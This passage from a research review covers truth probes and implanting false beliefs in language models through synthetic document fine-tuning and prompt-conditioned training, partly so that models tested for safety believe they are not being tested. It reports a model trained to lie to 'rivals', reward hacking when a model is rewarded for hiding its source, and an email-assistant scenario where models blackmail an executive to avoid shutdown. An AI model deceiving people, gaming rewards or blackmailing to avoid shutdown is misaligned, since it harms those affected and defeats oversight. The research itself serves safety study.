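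The new probe's training data combine the simple statements from the second row of the first table with questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, asked under a system prompt that orders the model to answer "No". The researchers supplied both answers and labelled "Yes" as the honest one. The model gave the obedient answer more than 99% of the probability shared between the two, so the honest answer was both disobedient and unlikely. Adding such questions raised the score under the shared character prompt from 0.885 to about 0.976. Questions about only cities and Spanish words raised it almost as much, so the improvement did not come from the new subject of chemical symbols.

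The new probe's training data resemble the tests for likelihood and compliance in structure, so its success on those tests is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is more informative, because it had seen none of them in training. It also reached an AUROC of 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4 with both replies under the character prompt. So in three models, the default answer remains readable while the model plays a character who denies it. However, these AUROCs would be the same if the character prompt shifted the probe's scores equally for true and false replies.

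The three confounds don't explain every failure. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 when both replies followed the character prompt. One possible reason is that the model answers the follow-up question in character, so when it plays a conspiracy theorist, it treats the statement that astronauts landed on the Moon as a lie.

The new probe's lowest score always came from a fictional character. The wizard scored 0.892 in Llama under the shared prompt and only 0.693 in Gemma 3. The Party member did better, with 0.988 in Llama, 0.858 in Gemma 3 and 0.972 in Gemma 4. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that these fictional worlds are consistent and described at length in the training text, so facts about them may be closely connected with facts about the real world inside the model. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that probes trained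 on real facts also separate true from false statements about fiction. A probe that responds to what holds in Harry Potter would score as true the wizard's reply that a winged horse is a living animal.

### Why compliant answers cannot identify a truth probe

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game to derive a simple mathematical explanation for the effect of compliance. A system prompt states that a secret bit is 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The bit exists only in the prompt, so its value is a contextual truth. Here t denotes the true bit and a denotes the answer the game prescribes.

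1. With an ally, a = t on every trial. Training a probe to predict t from these trials uses exactly the same activations and labels as training it to predict a, so both give the same probe.
2. With a rival, a = 1 − t on every trial.
3. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 reverses every comparison between two trials, so it turns an AUROC into one minus itself.

For any probe trained only on ally trials, it follows that on rival trials

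AUROC for a = 1 − AUROC for t.

If such a probe scores 0.006 as a detector of truth, it scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Both descriptions fit its training data equally well, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A score near 0 doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth, because reversing the probe's sign would rank the rival trials by truth almost perfectly.

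The figure of 0.006 comes from a Gemma-2-9B model that Jayabahu trained by reinforcement learning to play the game. The model always gave rivals a false answer, and 0.006 is the average score, at the last layer and across three training runs, of probes trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same rival trials. The derivation does not predict that a probe trained only on ally trials will always reverse. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969.

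Probes that do equally well on ordinary data can also give very different results elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on new ally trials. One came from ally trials with the system prompt under test, and the other from ally trials with a different system prompt. On the same rival trials, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. This is a reason for caution about Sturgeon and colleagues' retrained probes, since changing the probe could alter the gap fivefold in their work.

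Training on both kinds of trial is the same remedy that von Klinski and colleagues applied with their forced wrong answers. Jayabahu's mixed training used about twice as many examples, with no comparison at equal size, so the extra data may explain some of the improvement. The method also requires examples in which the model is already known to be answering falsely, which a developer watching for undiscovered deception may not have.

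A second problem is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe could find a copy of it that the model never uses. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, mixed probes were at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 later, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The later probes therefore can't simply be reading a copied word. But when the reward-trained Gemma played the original game, pushing its activations along the mixed probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, so the direction can be used to read the bit but gives little control over what the model says.

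Jayabahu's ally-trained probes often ranked rival trials correctly in the middle layers and reversed the ranking only in later ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. Probes usually recovered the model's knowledge rather than its stated answer, especially in the middle layers.

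Role-play data can also confound the assistant's default belief with world truth. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant answered wrongly, so the two labels agree throughout their dataset and their probe could be tracking either. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated a similar pair by collecting answers where the model's own judgement disagreed with the facts. Probes trained to detect correct answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. If von Klinski and colleagues' probe behaves the same way, it would track default belief and be wrong about the world wherever the assistant is mistaken.

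## A false fact in the system prompt, acted on or believed

A system prompt can supply a false fact without giving the model a character to play. Suppose it states that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asks how old Apple is. A model that ignores the statement counts from 1976, while one that follows it counts from 1995. The second model may cite the system prompt for the date or present the date as something it learned in training. It gives the same age either way, but only citing the prompt clearly shows that it has kept the supplied claim separate from its own knowledge.

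Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model that treats any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge. When asked how old Apple is, one of their models wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates". The purpose is safety testing, where a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so testers would like it to believe that it is not being tested.

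Their main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the supplied fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in either the answer or the written reasoning. Another language model judges the responses. By "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes. A model could score highly by silently playing along, as the models playing historical characters did.

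### Three tests of belief depth

The tests come largely from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, who compared implanted facts with genuine knowledge in three respects:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked for smart-oven code, for safety protocols in bakery kitchens, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
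- Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact when told to scrutinise it, when asked to find errors in a text that states it, or when a second model argues against it for four turns.
- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods. The first was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that Anthropic's Claude wrote for each fact. The second edited the weights to link a subject to a new answer. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

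Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompting and SDF both led the model to use the false facts in indirect tasks, but when challenged, the prompted model often abandoned them, while the SDF model usually defended them. SDF worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

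An ordinary truth probe did not distinguish prompting from SDF. Under both methods, it classified the false version of most facts as true and the true version as false. This fits the earlier finding that a premise in the prompt changes a claim's score. It also means that the probe can classify a false claim as true even when the model will soon abandon that claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that a high score for a false system prompt is a false positive on any measure.

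Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They then trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on SDF facts about events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training text ends) and on three of the five about earlier events.

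This probe partly detected a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted facts somewhat like suppositions. It also partly detected how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than web pages do. The researchers note that a model can represent two facts differently without disbelieving either. Smith and colleagues add that checking whether SDF has worked is essentially as hard as checking what an ordinary model believes.

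Labelling every training document as synthetic and meant to instil a false belief weakened the model's belief in only the most implausible facts. When the researchers instead trained the model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend that the facts were true, it no longer asserted them without that prompt. They suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction before documents reduced belief but didn't fully prevent it.

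### One model for thousands of facts

SDF needs a new round of training for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these with a single round, which they call prompt-conditioned SDF. They started with a bank of 10,280 false facts that Claude had written on 31 subjects, in four categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Light travels slower than sound in air |
| Subtle | Newton originally formulated his second law as F = ma |
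| Before the knowledge cutoff | CERN announced a mass of 122.5 GeV/c² for the Higgs boson in 2012 |
| After the knowledge cutoff | CERN announced a new fundamental force in March 2026 |

The method has three steps:

1. Claude writes several hundred documents for each fact, all assuming that it is true.
2. Training shows the model each document after a system prompt that contains only the document's fact, inside a tag labelled "facts". The model learns to predict the document and not the tag's contents.
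3. At test time, the researchers put an unseen fact in the tag and ask ordinary questions.

When trained on these documents alone, the model followed the facts, but it also drifted from its usual behaviour and began to mention the tag. So they added documents about true facts, which keep the model from treating the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers. They trained the main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on 1,025 facts and, for comparison, trained 25 separate SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

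This has a different aim from the training that made a small Qwen model follow its text more often. That training rewarded the model for giving the text's answer, whether or not it treated the answer as coming from the text.

### Acting on facts it has never seen

In one test, the tag states that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the user asks which North American capital has the highest altitude. On such questions about consequences, and on rough numerical estimates, the prompt-conditioned model used the unseen fact as its own knowledge nearly as often as the single-fact models did, except when the fact was dated after the cutoff. On practical tasks, such as fixing code or writing a travel guide, it cited the prompt much more often than the single-fact models did. The original model almost always cited the prompt when it followed a supplied fact.

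The model has no stored knowledge that contradicts facts about recent events, yet the result for them is weak. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that a prompt-conditioned model, which reads the fact only at test time and knows nothing else about the event, attributes the fact to the prompt. In Slocum and colleagues' stricter test, by contrast, SDF facts of this kind were the hardest to tell from genuine knowledge.

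Belief rose with the number of training facts. On simple questions about unseen facts, it was 0.09 in the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Beyond 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. The appendix gives lower figures for answers that don't cite the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000, so the main figures may include some answers that cite it.

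The researchers used 100 documents per fact, so the model trained on 10,000 facts also got 100 times as much text as the one trained on 100. The extra text alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because when they trained on 40 facts and increased the documents per fact from 1 to 500, belief without citing rose only from 0.21 to 0.32.

All of these unseen facts came from the same bank as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, belief without citing was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and about 0.6 after 4,000. The model generalises beyond the style of its training facts, but it needs more examples to do so.

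The gap was larger when the user pushed back. In this test, the user first asks whether the supplied claim is accurate, then twice tells the model that reliable sources contradict it. On a set of 80 facts, the original model asserted the false claim throughout in 0.6% of conversations and the prompt-conditioned model in 47%. In the comparison with the 25 single-fact models, those models kept asserting the false claim more often. They also did better on questions that presuppose the truth, such as a question about the best ferry routes for seeing New York's skyline.

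### Counting words that mean "false"

To look for disbelief that the answers might hide, Sutradhar and Roger decoded the model's middle layers into words. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced. Decoding a middle layer as if it were the last one assumes that both use the same coordinates, which they often don't. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones. Averaging that effect over many texts gives a matrix J_ℓ, and the scores for each word are

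softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, norm is the model's usual rescaling before its output, and W contains the vector u of every word. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation, on average across contexts, disposes the model to say now or later.

For each activation, the researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words were among 50 English and Chinese words meaning something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". The table shows the average count over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, from the end of the tag to the start of the user's message.

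| Model | Fact in the system prompt | Words meaning "false" among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Single-fact SDF | the false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| Single-fact SDF | a false fact that another model trained on | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned | true | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned | false, not seen in training | 0.013 |

The original model's activations reflect that a fact is false as soon as the fact has appeared in the text. The prompt-conditioned model shows almost no difference between true and false facts, like a single-fact model processing the fact it was trained on. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the low counts don't come from applying the original model's lens to changed activations.

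However, some of the change isn't specific to the tag. The count for simple false statements in the system prompt without a tag fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, it fell from 1.46 to almost zero. Training therefore made the model less likely to register any falsehood in its system prompt, and the tag removed most of the remaining count.

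The measure also captures what a model is disposed to say, which training can change directly. An editing step had removed all hedging from the documents. A model that has learned to write confidently after the tag should be less disposed to say "false" there, even if other activations still carry the information. *Verbalizable Representations* offers some evidence for this concern, since training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted made words for those principles appear in its lens readings during uninterrupted text.

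The list of words could also miss a model that treats the fact as a supposition, because the English words include "false" and "bogus" but not "fictional" or "pretend". The lens showed a version of Claude marking its own replies as fictional while it played another character. Repeating the count with words for fiction and pretence would help show whether the prompt-conditioned model takes the tagged fact as true of the world or only in its context.

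The count did not predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would defend under pushback (rank correlation +0.03 across the 80 facts). The low average is good evidence that the trained model no longer readily flags these claims as false, but it is little evidence of how firmly the model holds any one of them.

### Rewarding a model for not citing its prompt

To make the model cite the prompt even less, Sutradhar and Roger added GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers. An answer about a supplied fact earned a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact and never named the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. This made the model cite the prompt less on tasks outside the reward training, where its belief rate matched that of the single-fact models on some tests. With this training, the share of claims that survived pushback also rose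 from 47% to 55%, but the model did slightly worse on questions that presuppose the truth.

The reward is almost the same as the belief rate, so the model could have learned to hide its source without believing the fact more strongly. The researchers warn of this themselves, and their early attempts show how it can happen. At a higher learning rate, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

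The judge can also be lenient even when no reward is involved. One question asked how many years separate the founding of Facebook and the creation of Python, "based on this account". The prompt-conditioned model reasoned that Mark Zuckerberg had created Python in 2015 "as per the given account", and the judge still counted this as belief without citing.

The lens is a partial check because the reward didn't use it. The count stayed low after reinforcement learning, and facts with higher counts now tended to show weaker resistance to pushback (rank correlation −0.37). But rewarding the model for never mentioning the prompt also affects what it is disposed to say, so the two measures aren't fully independent.

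Most of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Larger models have firmer knowledge and may more readily detect conflicts between it and a supplied fact. In the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.6, belief reached about 0.9 after 1,000 training facts, but belief without citing never exceeded 0.2, so most of the apparent belief came from openly following the tag. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models believed facts implanted by ordinary SDF at least as strongly as smaller models did, so size seems to be a particular problem for facts supplied in the prompt.

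The first attempt at the intended use also failed. In a scenario from earlier safety research, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive will shut it down and that he is having an affair. The 8-billion-weight model almost never resorted to blackmail, so there was nothing for a supplied fact to change. After both kinds of training, the 27-billion-weight model resorted to blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with a tagged fact stating that the situation was real, and in 13 of 120 without it. The training itself had a much larger effect, reducing blackmail from 121 of 240 runs to 33 of 240. To learn how the original model would behave, a tester would first have to account for that change.

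### Telling real things from invented ones

Training on false documents can also damage a model more generally. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that this training made true and false statements harder to separate linearly, although training on mathematics also changed the model's judgements of truth. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes models that could recall an implanted fact when asked but ignored it in later tasks. Some also ended their answers in gibberish, which happened in 2% to 10% of responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

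Sutradhar and Roger found no clear loss on three standard benchmarks, for either the prompt-conditioned model or the single-fact ones. They then tested whether the models could still tell real things from unreal ones. They asked "Is e real or fictional? It is", where e is the name of a thing, and calculated

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

from the probabilities of the next word. They averaged p(e) over three wordings and three system prompts. One set of 24 pairs matched famous fiction with real things of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. Another matched invented names with real ones, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine. The separation is the average p(e) for the real things minus the average for the others, so a perfect score is 1.

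| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, invented names | p(e) for invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Single-fact SDF (average of 25 models) | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

All the models still recognised the real things, with an average p(e) of at least 0.946, and their errors were in accepting things that don't exist. After training on documents about one false fact, a model gave an average probability of about a third that an unrelated invented mineral, river or company was real. The prompt-conditioned model accepted invented things much less, and both kinds of model still recognised most famous fiction as fiction. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of Bikini Bottom and Norminsk, statements about places from no known story disturbed models' answers more than familiar fiction did.

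The comparison favours the prompt-conditioned model partly because none of the three system prompts supplied a fact. Its extra training data had taught it to answer like the original model when no fact is supplied, whereas a single-fact model has no comparable way to turn its fact off. A tester would use the model with a false fact in the tag, and it is unclear whether it would still separate real from invented things equally well.
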